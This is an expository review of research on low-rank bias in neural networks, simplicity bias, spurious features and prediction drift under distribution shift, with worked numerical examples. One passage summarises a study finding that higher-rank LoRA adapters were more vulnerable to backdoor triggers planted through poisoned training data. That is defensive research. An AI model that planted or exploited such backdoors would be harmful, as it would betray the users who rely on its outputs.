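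*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) was able to use larger training sets by restricting every weight to 1 or −1 and estimating how many weight settings have each level of accuracy. With 30 handwritten digits for training, a typical random network of the basic design that fit the training data perfectly had a test accuracy of 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so gradient descent mattered less with more data but was still 13.5 points better. Adding one convolutional layer, which is a weak test of depth, improved the typical random network in three of six comparisons and made it worse in the other three.

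Depth can also favor low rank under gradient descent without weight decay. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies deep linear classifiers whose input features are also trainable. Suppose every matrix has Frobenius norm 1 and r equal nonzero singular values of 1/√r. If the matrices are aligned, the product of L + 1 of them has norm r^(−L/2). With L = 4, the norm is 1/81 for the nine dimensions of neural collapse with ten classes, but 1/4 for two dimensions. The two-dimensional arrangement therefore gives class scores about 20 times as large from weights of the same size, which can lower the training loss even though the angles between classes are smaller.

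In ten-class experiments by Garrod and colleagues, the effective rank of the scores fell as depth increased. They also found that greater width pushes randomly initialised networks toward higher rank, which matches the direction of the Guess and Check result.

These findings limit how far Huh and colleagues' work generalises. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) cites that work, among other papers, to support the idea that deep networks prefer simple fits to the data, and proposes that this preference strengthens as models get bigger. Huh and colleagues make a narrower claim, about representations and depth only. Models can also grow in width, which raises rank in the linear networks above.

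### Bias or failed optimisation

Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks 64 units wide on 128 examples of a linear function, varying the function's rank from 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted every function, but the training loss rose with depth, especially for high-rank functions. We would expect this if depth favours low rank, but also if deep plain networks are hard to train.

Solutions exist at any depth, since a linear network of full width can represent a matrix of any rank, and a ReLU network can do the same on a bounded set of inputs if its biases are large enough to keep every unit active. Huh and colleagues tried ten learning rates for each ReLU network and trained for 24,000 epochs (passes through the data), but they acknowledge that a better optimiser might succeed. In a separate sweep on a deep linear network, training diverged at a learning rate of 0.1, stalled at a loss of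 0.08 with a rate of 0.05, and was still improving after 10,000 epochs at the lowest rates. That looks more like a hard optimisation problem than a preference among solutions. The conjecture is about which solution a search finds when many fit, so a run that finds none is poor evidence for or against it.

The two explanations may share a cause. Everett measures the rank of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input. In a plain network, this Jacobian is a product of matrices, one per layer, so its effective rank falls with depth much as it does for the random products above. The error signal that adjusts the early layers passes back through a similar product. If only a few directions survive, the early layers receive little information about most kinds of error.

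Everett trained networks of many depths and initial scales on CIFAR-10, with several learning rates for each. In one common design, accuracy dropped toward chance where the Jacobian's effective rank was only 1–2% of the width before training. The low starting rank that Huh and colleagues consider a useful bias can therefore accompany a failure to learn. This is a correlation, since depth and initial scale affect more than rank.

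Orthogonal initial weights help separate the explanations, because a product of orthogonal matrices has equal singular values at any depth. The identity matrix is orthogonal, and gradient descent from a small multiple of it still favoured low rank in the linear problems discussed earlier. Gradient descent can therefore reach a low-rank solution without a low-rank start.

### Splitting one layer into several

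Adding ordinary layers changes which functions a network can compute, so Huh and colleagues isolate the effect of depth with linear over-parameterisation, which replaces a single matrix W with a product W_d ⋯ W₁ with no nonlinearity between the factors. For example, a layer from 512 units to 256 has 131,072 weights. Replacing its matrix with two factors, one 256 × 512 and one 512 × 512, raises the number of trained weights to 393,216, and the factors can be multiplied back into one matrix after training. For a convolutional layer, the extra factors are 1 × 1 convolutions.

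Huh and colleagues applied this to a network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They compared it with penalties that target rank or weight size directly, and obtained these test accuracies, in percent:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Twofold expansion | 89.1 | 61.2 |
| Fourfold expansion | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Eightfold expansion | 88.0 | 61.5 |
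| Penalty on effective rank | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| Penalty on nuclear norm | 87.0 | 58.1 |
| Control of stable rank | 87.6 | 58.3 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 87.4 | 60.0 |

The expanded network made a large gain of 6.5 points on CIFAR-100 and learned lower-rank representations. If low rank caused the gain, penalising effective rank should also have helped, but it added only 0.2 points. The simplest penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, did much better than any method that targeted rank. Huh and colleagues suggest that over-parameterisation combines the biases of depth and gradient descent in a way that no penalty reproduces. Over-parameterisation also speeds up training, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to rank.

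On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, twofold expansion improved AlexNet by 1.8 points, ResNet10 by 0.9 and ResNet18 by 0.4. ResNet34 and deeper networks showed no noticeable gain. Huh and colleagues expected this pattern because they thought deeper networks already have enough of the bias and that more of it becomes harmful. But they also had to retune weight decay for the larger models, and splitting a matrix makes weight decay favour low rank. The ImageNet gains therefore can't be attributed to parameter volume alone.

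In both the original and the expanded CIFAR-100 networks, the effective rank of the weights dropped early in training and then slowly rose again. Huh and colleagues write that existing theory does not explain this. Yet effective rank also falls and then rises in linear networks that start from small weights, though the resemblance may be superficial, since the convolutional networks started from weights of ordinary size. The conjecture does not predict how effective rank changes during training, because it only compares how many weight settings give each rank.

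### Residual networks and transformers

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a linear layer W effectively becomes W + I, where I is the identity matrix. Huh and colleagues found that the effective rank of linear residual networks stopped falling after about eight layers. Everett's analysis explains this using the Jacobian of two blocks. If J₁ and J₂ are the derivatives of the blocks' own computations, the Jacobian is (I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. Only the last term multiplies the two derivatives together, and the identity term keeps every direction.

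How much of the Jacobian's rank remains at depth depends on where the network normalises its activations. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which rescales the running sum after every block. Each block then contributes equally, and the rank collapses with depth. This design failed to train in Everett's CIFAR-10 experiments. Most current transformers use Pre-Norm, which rescales only the input to each block's computation. The running sum grows, so later blocks change it proportionally less and the rank levels off. Every Pre-Norm network on the CIFAR-10 grid kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained successfully. The drawback is that late blocks do little, so the network behaves more like a collection of shallow networks.

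These networks contained a transformer's feedforward blocks but not its attention layers, and Everett measured rank mainly before training. The rank of the representations also depended on the number of matrices per block. After 512 blocks, a single direction carried nearly all of the representations' squared size when each block had one matrix followed by ReLU, and 70% when each block had two matrices, as in a transformer. That 70% still means a stable rank of only about 1.4, although the effective rank remained a substantial fraction of the width.

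*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that adding a random update to a rank-deficient representation matrix raises its exact rank with probability one. This is because matrices below full rank occupy zero volume among all matrices. The result is compatible with the conjecture of Huh and colleagues, which is about effective rank rather than exact rank.

Weight decay may lead trained residual networks to low rank even where skip connections keep extra depth from lowering the rank of random networks. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, favours low-rank functions in infinitely deep networks, using a definition of rank that covers nonlinear functions. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds that, with suitable hyperparameters, residual networks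 keep a bias towards low bottleneck rank, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions through which a function can be squeezed. This bias comes from the matrices that carry the input into the running sum and the output out of it.

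## Simplicity bias: relying on few input features

A network with low-rank weights responds weakly, or not at all, to many directions of its input. This resembles simplicity bias, but researchers use "simple" in at least four senses, and low rank matches only one of them well.

### Four meanings of "simple"

- **Few input directions:** changing the input along any other direction leaves the output unchanged.
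- **A simple boundary:** a flat surface, or a few flat pieces, separates the classes.
- **Early learning:** the function appears early in training. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews evidence that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, and slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.
- **A short description:** a short formula or program specifies the function.

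Low rank captures the dependence on few input directions. If the first weight matrix has rank 1, the output depends on the input x only through a single number, z = w · x. The network can still do something complicated with z, for example:

f(x) = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 1) + 2 ReLU(z − 2) − 2 ReLU(z − 3) + …

This function zigzags between 0 and 1. With 1,000 hidden units it has 1,000 segments, so a classifier that compares f with 0.5 has a boundary with about 1,000 parallel pieces. The hidden units all have the same weight vector w and differ only in their biases, so both weight matrices have rank 1. With other output weights, the network could fit any 1,000 labels along the line, including random ones, which have no short description.

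A rule with a short description can also depend on every input direction. One example is the rule "the vector x has length greater than 1". Early learning is more closely related to low rank, at least in linear networks, where training adds directions one at a time. But the order depends on how strong each direction is in the data, and a strong feature isn't necessarily simple.

### A simple feature and many complex ones

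*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the decision boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. In one of the paper's datasets, each example has 50 coordinates. The first coordinate is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. Each of the other 49 is a "5-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 coordinates is enough to classify every example correctly.

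To find out which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues randomised some of them by substituting values from other examples, which breaks their connection with the label. They then computed the AUC, which is 1 if the network scores every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 if its scores are uninformative. Randomising the simple coordinate lowered the AUC to 0.5. Randomising all 49 complex coordinates left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

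The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs. A network with 2,000 hidden units still ignored the complex features when there were 249 of them.

The networks preferred the simple coordinate even when this lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, noise limited a classifier using only the simple coordinate to 95% accuracy, while one using any single complex coordinate could still reach 100%. The trained networks reached only 94–95% on test data, and randomising the simple coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix this.

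Shah and colleagues also stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs. One class paired the digit 0 with cars, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Rank can't explain which features the networks used, because a network that used only one slab would depend on one input direction, just like a network that used only the simple coordinate. In another dataset, the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs. The networks relied only on the 5-slab, so they learned a function of one input direction with a four-piece boundary.

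### A definition by projection

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, instead define simplicity bias by the number of input directions that a network uses. Let P be a projection matrix of rank k, which keeps k directions of the input and removes the rest, and let P⊥ be the projection that keeps only the rest. A network has this bias if some P meets three conditions:

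- The rank k is much smaller than the number of input dimensions.
- For random inputs x and x′, the mixed input Px + P⊥x′ receives the same predicted class as x with probability at least 1 − ε₁.
- A new model trained only on P⊥x has an accuracy within ε₂ of the original network's.

Both ε₁ and ε₂ must be small. Without the condition on the new model, every linear classifier for two classes would qualify, because it depends on only one direction by construction, even if the other directions contain nothing useful.

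Morwani and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width have this bias on data whose coordinates are independent of each other within each class. Coordinate x₁ must also separate the classes linearly, with values of at least γ in one class and at most −γ in the other. No other coordinate can separate them linearly, but a nonlinear rule using at least one of the others must be able to classify every example correctly.

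Their main theorem concerns the "rich" regime, in which the initial weights are small enough for training to change them substantially. If gradient flow converges in this regime, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier. For γ ≥ 1, there is only one such classifier, and its output is proportional to

ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − γx₁)

This formula contains none of the other coordinates, so the definition holds with k = 1 and ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.

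In the "lazy" regime, the initial weights are larger and hardly change during training, so the network is nearly linear in its weights, though not in its inputs. The theorem for this regime covers a narrower dataset, in which the first coordinate is exactly γ or −γ and every other coordinate is 0 in one class and either 1 or −1 in the other. If there are enough coordinates and γ lies between 7 and a small multiple of the square root of the number of coordinates, replacing every coordinate except the first never changes the predicted class.

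In both theorems the linear feature is stronger as well as simpler, so they don't separate the effect of simplicity from that of strength. The two classes are at least 2 apart along the linear feature in the rich regime and at least 14 apart in the lazy regime, but their closest values in any other coordinate are at most 1 apart. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem in a theorem for a more specialised dataset, which has one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. The network learns to rely on the linear coordinate even if its margin is much smaller than the slab's.

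### Tests on ImageNet and Waterbirds

Morwani and colleagues then tested the definition on real images. They froze a ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and trained a network with one hidden layer on its 2,048 output features. The "input directions" in these tests are therefore combinations of ResNet features, not pixels. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of waterbirds and landbirds whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird.

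In the rich regime, the effective rank of the first weight matrix (computed from squared singular values) fell sharply during training, so they built P from the matrix's top singular directions. In the lazy regime the rank stayed high, so they kept the trained network fixed and searched for a P such that its predictions were correct on Px and uninformative on P⊥x. The table gives their results. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and all figures except the number of directions are percentages.

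| Dataset and regime | Directions in P | Class changes after swapping the other directions | Class changes after swapping the directions in P | Accuracy | Accuracy of second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rich | 150 | 13.1 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| ImageNet, lazy | 200 | 18.2 | 99.7 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| Waterbirds, rich | 3 | 6.8 | 36.0 | 90.3 | 89.9 |
| Waterbirds, lazy | 6 | 20.7 | 46.0 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
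| Imagenette, rich | 10 | 12.0 | 89.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 |
| Imagenette, lazy | 15 | 11.3 | 89.8 | 80.3 | 77.3 |
| Imagenette, two classes, rich | 1 | 6.4 | 47.0 | 93.4 | 91.4 |
| Imagenette, two classes, lazy | 1 | 5.5 | 47.7 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

The most striking result is for ImageNet in the rich regime, where replacing 1,898 of the 2,048 directions with those of another image changed the predicted class only 13% of the time. A second model trained on those 1,898 directions was almost as accurate as the original. With two classes, the predicted class can't change much more than 50% of the time, because two random images often belong to the same class.

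The use of 1 or 10 directions on Imagenette is less surprising, because a linear classifier needs only one direction for two classes and at most nine for ten. On ImageNet, a linear classifier could use up to 999. The invariance was also weaker than in Shah and colleagues' datasets. Swapping the unused directions changed the class scores by 16–39% in the rich regime, although the top class usually stayed the same.

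In an earlier version of their paper, Morwani and colleagues report that swapping the unused directions on Waterbirds barely changed the original accuracy of 91.9%, but swapping the three used ones lowered it to 62.5%. The network therefore depends on those three directions, but the result doesn't show that they represent the background, which is what matters for a distribution shift in which backgrounds stop matching the birds.

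The lazy results show that simplicity bias doesn't require low-rank weights. An extreme example is a network whose first weight matrix is the identity, which has full rank, but whose output layer uses only one coordinate. Swapping directions and checking how the predictions change is therefore a safer way to find out which ones a network uses than measuring the rank of a weight matrix.

Morwani and colleagues also combined the original model with the second model, which was trained on unused directions. This ensemble was more robust to random noise in the ResNet features than an ensemble of two ordinary models. On Waterbirds, when two models were trained independently in the usual way, about 97% of the more accurate model's mistakes were also made by the other. For the original and second models, the overlap was about 85%. On ImageNet, the figures were 93% and 88%. Still, 85% is much more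 overlap than we would expect if one model relied on the background and the other on the bird.

### Networks that choose a linear classifier

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a preference for linear boundaries without assuming infinite width. The result applies to two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained by gradient flow from small initial weights. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that whenever x belongs to one class, −x belongs to the other. The network then converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin, even though it could represent a nonlinear boundary.

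When the data are symmetric, a linear classifier achieves the largest margin for a given total of squared weights. A hidden unit with input weights w and output weight a can be paired with its opposite, which has weights −w and −a. Leaky ReLU satisfies φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z, where α is its slope for negative inputs, so together the two units compute a linear function of the input. Replacing every unit with such a pair, rescaled to keep the total squared weights the same, never reduces the margin on symmetric data.

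The harder part of the proof is showing that gradient flow reaches this optimum rather than another KKT point. Lyu and colleagues show that the weights of the hidden units line up in two directions early in training and stay aligned. The first weight matrix is therefore close to rank 2 or less, as in Frei and colleagues' results for nearly perpendicular inputs.

Lyu and colleagues prove that adding just three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead gradient flow to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin. In these cases, the preference for a simple boundary comes from training, since a solution with a larger margin exists.

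### Confident mistakes on shifted inputs

Suppose colour and shape each take a value of 1 or −1 and both predict the class in training. A network whose score for the positive class is 5 × colour assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, to the class that the colour indicates. If a shift reverses the colours but leaves the shapes alone, the network is wrong about every input and still 99.3% confident. A network with the score 2.5 × colour + 2.5 × shape would be equally confident in training. After the shift, its score would be 0 and its probability would fall to 50%, which indicates that the inputs have changed.

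Shah and colleagues make the same point about their networks, whose scores hardly changed even when all the complex features contradicted the simple one. They conclude that methods that detect shift from a network's outputs may fail in such cases. Kang and colleagues studied a different response, in which predictions drift toward a constant. That drift requires the network's internal signal to weaken, but in Shah and colleagues' tests the simple feature the network relies on is present at full strength.

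*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) describes a network trained on images that each combined a digit with a photograph. The label depended only on the photograph, but the digit 1 appeared only with cars and cats, and another digit appeared only with trucks and dogs. In the test images, any digit could appear with any photograph. When a 1 appeared, the network predicted a car or a cat 99.7% of the time, and it classified 99% of the dogs shown with a 1 as cats. It had used the digit to narrow the options and the photograph only to choose between them.

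A feature that predicts the label in training but not after a shift is called spurious. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data are usually simple. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious feature and minimising test loss on data like the training data, so relying on one isn't necessarily a failure of training.

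### Retraining the last layer

A network can compute a feature internally without using it in its predictions. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson used this fact to propose deep feature reweighting, which keeps the network's representations and retrains only the last layer on data from the target distribution. They argued that this is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations.

Retraining the last layer can make a network rely on a different feature even when its representation is low-rank. Suppose a representation has two directions, with the background at a scale of 1 and the bird's shape at a scale of 0.1. Its stable rank is only 1.01, but retraining can change the last layer's weights from 5 on the background and 0 on the shape to 0 and 50. The network then responds to shape as strongly as it previously responded to the background. This works as long as earlier layers haven't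 removed the shape feature and it stands out from the noise.

Morwani and colleagues' second models support the reply, since the frozen ResNet features clearly held useful information that the original models did not use. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) offer more direct evidence in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose background colour matched the label in 95% of cases. A separate decoder could reconstruct both the digit and the colour from the network's representations, even for images where the two did not match.

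In Du's experiment, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the mixed test images from 49.2% to 68.1%, still well below the 87.8% reached by a network trained on the photographs alone. The original network mainly confused vehicles with other vehicles and animals with other animals. Even before retraining, it told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time. During training, it had to use the photograph to tell cars from cats, but it could always use the digit to tell cars from trucks. In Park and colleagues' digits, by contrast, 5% of the images had mismatched colours, so keeping information about the digit still helped the network during training.

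Two more recent papers help explain the loss. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shallow layers contribute mostly by encoding the spurious feature, while deep layers contribute mostly by forgetting the better one. If so, little of the better feature may remain by the last layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) points out that deep feature reweighting lacks a theoretical justification for its premise that networks learn both features. In the paper's model, the true label depends on a quadratic combination of inputs, and the simpler spurious feature competes with and eventually suppresses this signal.

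A correction that uses only a few directions can also help. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, give more weight to examples where the model assigns the true label a low probability. They find the directions in which the representations of the weighted examples vary most, then learn a correction to the class scores using only those directions. On one set of hospital records, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 6.1 points, from a baseline of 72.1%, without any information about which groups mattered. On another, it added only 0.9 points. The results suggest that a few directions can hold enough information to correct some errors, but the experiments didn't test whether low rank caused those errors.

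### Does rank predict reliance?

Park and colleagues tested the connection with rank more directly. They varied how often colour matched the label and found that the entropy of the representations' singular values fell as the match became more reliable. They then added a penalty that lowers rank by making the features correlated, without using labels. Accuracy on images with mismatched colours dropped quickly, while accuracy on matching images held up fairly well. In a version with two background colours, average accuracy over the four combinations of matching and mismatched colours fell from 58.4% to 39.1%. The decoder also could no longer recover the digit properly, and its reconstruction followed the colour.

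This is good evidence that forcing rank down can keep a network from learning a harder feature, but weaker evidence that we can tell from a network's rank whether it relies on a spurious one. According to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), if every training example follows the shortcut, the network converges to the same neural-collapse geometry as a network trained on unbiased data. The rank is then the same too, so we can't use it to tell whether the network sorted the images by colour or by shape.

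*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) also suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the data. It compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that sets the non-zero singular values of each update to approximately 1. Weak directions then grow as fast as strong ones, and the network no longer learns one direction at a time. In one experiment, every training image of a digit also had a bright pixel whose position revealed the label. The network trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, the result reversed, and the Muon network did better on images without the pixel. The pixel was arguably the simpler feature throughout, so SGD seems to have favoured whichever feature was stronger.

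In another experiment, low rank helped. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats to seven output formats through a shared layer, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With SGD, the shared layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the task, and the network also worked on pairings left out of training. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairings equally well, but the layer's effective rank was much higher and the network failed on the new pairings.

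Fine-tuning results are just as mixed. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) varied the rank of LoRA adapters from 4 to 512 on deliberately corrupted training data. Low ranks were more vulnerable to attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, while high ranks were more vulnerable to backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger that predicts a chosen label. A backdoor trigger is a kind of spurious feature, so higher rank meant more reliance on a spurious feature here. But an artificial trigger may behave differently from a natural background, and an adapter's rank isn't the rank of the whole network.

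Switching optimisers changes many things besides rank, but it may be possible to vary rank with a single optimiser. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that training with Muon in small batches brings back one-at-a-time learning and low-rank intermediate solutions, because the noise lets the size of the gradient affect the update again. Researchers could therefore keep the optimiser and data fixed, vary the batch size, and check whether reliance on a spurious feature changes along with the rank.

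## Why predictions on shifted inputs can drift to a constant

Kang and colleagues observed that as images or texts move away from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a single fixed prediction, which they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). This differs from the erratic behaviour and confident mistakes that many researchers expect on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues explain the drift by the low rank of the network's weights, which makes their work the most direct proposal for how low rank affects behaviour under distribution shift.

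### The optimal constant solution

The OCS is the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input:

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss. The inputs don't appear in the formula, so the OCS depends only on the labels and the loss.

| Loss | What the network predicts | OCS |
|---|---|---|
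| Cross-entropy | a probability for each class | each class's share of the training labels |
| Squared error | a number | the average label |
| Gaussian likelihood | a mean and a standard deviation | the mean and standard deviation of the labels |

For example, suppose a network predicts people's ages from photographs, and the training ages have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20. With the Gaussian loss, it might predict 62 ± 4 for a clear photograph. The hypothesis is that the prediction would move toward 35 ± 20 if the photograph were badly blurred.

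For a classifier with ten equally common classes, the OCS is 10% for each class, so drifting toward it means losing confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on shifted inputs. Kang and colleagues extend this to other losses. With the Gaussian loss, they found that the predicted spread grew as inputs shifted, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink toward zero.

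They also trained networks to predict rewards. Choosing the correct class earns 1, choosing a wrong class earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, each class is correct a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. To approach the OCS, the predicted reward for the correct class has to fall from 1 toward −3.5. The predictions did approach the OCS on increasingly noisy photographs of cars.

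### Measuring shift and drift

The main experiments used eight datasets, with five training runs for each. Some shifts were artificial, such as noise in CIFAR-10 photographs or blur in pictures of faces. Others were natural, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, skin images from patients in other countries, and Amazon reviews by other users. The models were convolutional networks for images and DistilBERT, a small transformer, for text.

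To measure shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the evaluation data from the training data. Their OOD ("out of distribution") score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to the correct label on the evaluation data. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For images, the classifier was linear and used features from a pretrained ResNet18.

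They measured drift as the average distance between the predictions and the OCS over the evaluation data. For the reward models, they used squared error. For the other models, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With ten equally frequent classes, this divergence is ln 10 minus the entropy of the prediction. It is about 2.2 when the prediction puts 99% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, about 0.5 when it puts 50% on one class and spreads the rest evenly, and 0 at the OCS.

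Averaging each prediction's distance from the OCS is safer than averaging the predictions themselves. If a two-class network labels half of the shifted images "car" and half "truck", with complete certainty, its average prediction is 50–50. This average matches the OCS even though every individual prediction is as far from the OCS as possible.

Predictions moved closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures have weaknesses. The OOD score measures how easy it is to tell the new data from the training data, which may not match how hard the new data is for the network to classify. For example, a set containing only the red cars from the training distribution would get a high score, although the network might classify them perfectly.

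The distance measure is informative only if the evaluation sets have similar mixes of labels. If 90% of the training labels are class A and 10% are class B, a fully confident prediction of A has a divergence of 0.11 from the OCS, while a fully confident prediction of B has a divergence of 2.3. An evaluation set with more examples of A would therefore seem closer to the OCS even if every prediction were correct and fully confident.

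The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because the shifted test set kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Kang and colleagues did this to amplify the shift, but networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data. Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly with an average confidence of 95%, and the rest incorrectly with an average confidence of 60%. Keeping only the mistakes lowers its average confidence from 91.5% to 60% without any distribution shift. The filter could also change the mix of labels.

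### How shifted inputs lose their signal

The proposed explanation is that training inputs produce representations that line up with the leading directions of the weight matrices, while shifted inputs line up less well and so produce a weaker signal. In this account, the biases then largely determine the output, and the output they produce on their own is close to the optimal constant solution (OCS).

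Kang and colleagues tested this on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as shifted inputs. With φ(x) standing for the representation that enters a layer with weight matrix W, they measured three quantities:

- the average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² on shifted inputs, relative to its average on unshifted inputs
- the share of ‖φ(x)‖² that lies along the leading singular directions of W, at one layer
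- the network's output when they set Wφ(x) to zero at one of the last layers, leaving only the constants

In the later layers, the first quantity fell as the shift grew, more so in deeper layers. The second also fell as the shift grew. The third was close to the OCS for both ordinary classifiers and reward models. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet gave similar results on sketches and artistic renditions.

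The trends were also similar with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither. Layer normalisation rescales every representation to roughly the same size, which should erase shrinkage from earlier layers, so a weaker signal just after it presumably comes from the representation's direction.

As an example, let a single layer have the rank-1 weight matrix 5uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. It maps a representation φ to 5(v · φ)u. Suppose all representations have length 1, and v · φ is 0.9 for a training input and 0.2 for a shifted one. The signals then have lengths 4.5 and 1.0. If we use these lengths as the scores of a two-class classifier without a bias, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−4.5)), or 99%, on the training input and 73% on the shifted one. If v · φ were 0, the confidence would be 50%, which is the OCS for two equally frequent classes.

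How much the signal shrinks also depends on the other singular values. Suppose the matrix has singular values 5 and 4, and the rest of each representation lies along the second direction. The signals now have lengths 4.83 and 4.05, so the shifted signal is only 16% weaker, instead of 78%. Alignment alone therefore can't show that a signal shrinks, because it doesn't measure how strongly the layer acts on the remaining directions.

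### Why the shrinkage grows with depth

In the rank-1 example, all the shrinkage happens in a single layer, whose output is 4.5u for the training input and 1.0u for the shifted one. If the following ReLU layers have no biases, they preserve the ratio between these outputs, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. The training signal therefore stays 4.5 times as large as the shifted one at every later layer, whatever the rank of the later matrices. Kang and colleagues instead observed shrinkage that grows from layer to layer, which requires an additional mechanism.

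One possibility is that the layers are only approximately low-rank. Suppose each layer doubles the signal along v and halves it along a perpendicular direction, and its output directions match the input directions of the next layer. Without ReLU, the same two representations change as follows:

| Layers passed | Length, training input | Length, shifted input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
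| 1 | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 7.20 | 1.60 | 0.22 |

The ratio falls over the first two layers and then levels off at 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, because by then each signal lies almost entirely along v. It would fall further only if later layers had different leading directions and the shifted representation also aligned poorly with those.

Negative biases can remove the signal completely. Suppose a training input's score of 4.5 and a shifted input's score of 1.0 each pass through a chain of single ReLU units with weight 1 and bias −0.5. After two units, the training signal is 3.5 and the shifted signal is 0. Later layers receive no information about the shifted input, so they produce the same output for every input whose signal has fallen to 0. The measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities, and more than one may occur in the same network.

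### Why the constant can be near the OCS

When the signal vanishes, the network's output is constant, but this constant needn't be the OCS. For example, suppose a network's only feature equals the target output, which is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. A weight of 1 and a bias of 0 fit the data perfectly. If an unfamiliar input produces no signal, the output is 0 and the network classifies the input as a clear negative, whereas the OCS would be 0.5 if the two classes were equally common.

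A preference for small weights can move the constant toward the OCS. Suppose instead that each class has its own feature, so positive examples have the representation (1, 0) and negative examples have (0, 1). With a bias of b, the weights 1 − b and −b fit the data. If weight decay doesn't apply to the bias, the fit with the smallest penalty minimises (1 − b)² + b², which gives b = 0.5.

This bias would still be 0.5 if three quarters of the training examples were positive, although the OCS would then be 0.75. The class proportions don't affect the bias because all examples of a class have the same representation, as in neural collapse. If every example had its own perpendicular direction, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm would have a bias equal to the average label, which is the OCS. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have classes of equal or nearly equal size, so we can't tell from measurements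 on them which of these constants a network learns. Networks trained on very unequal classes would be a better test.

Kang and colleagues also analyse a ReLU network with a single bias b added to its output, trained on two classes with labels 1 and −1. They use the exponential loss e^(−y · f(x)), which behaves much like the logistic loss for large margins. They show that if gradient flow converges in direction, b is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples with the smallest margin. They argue that b approximates the OCS if these points have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

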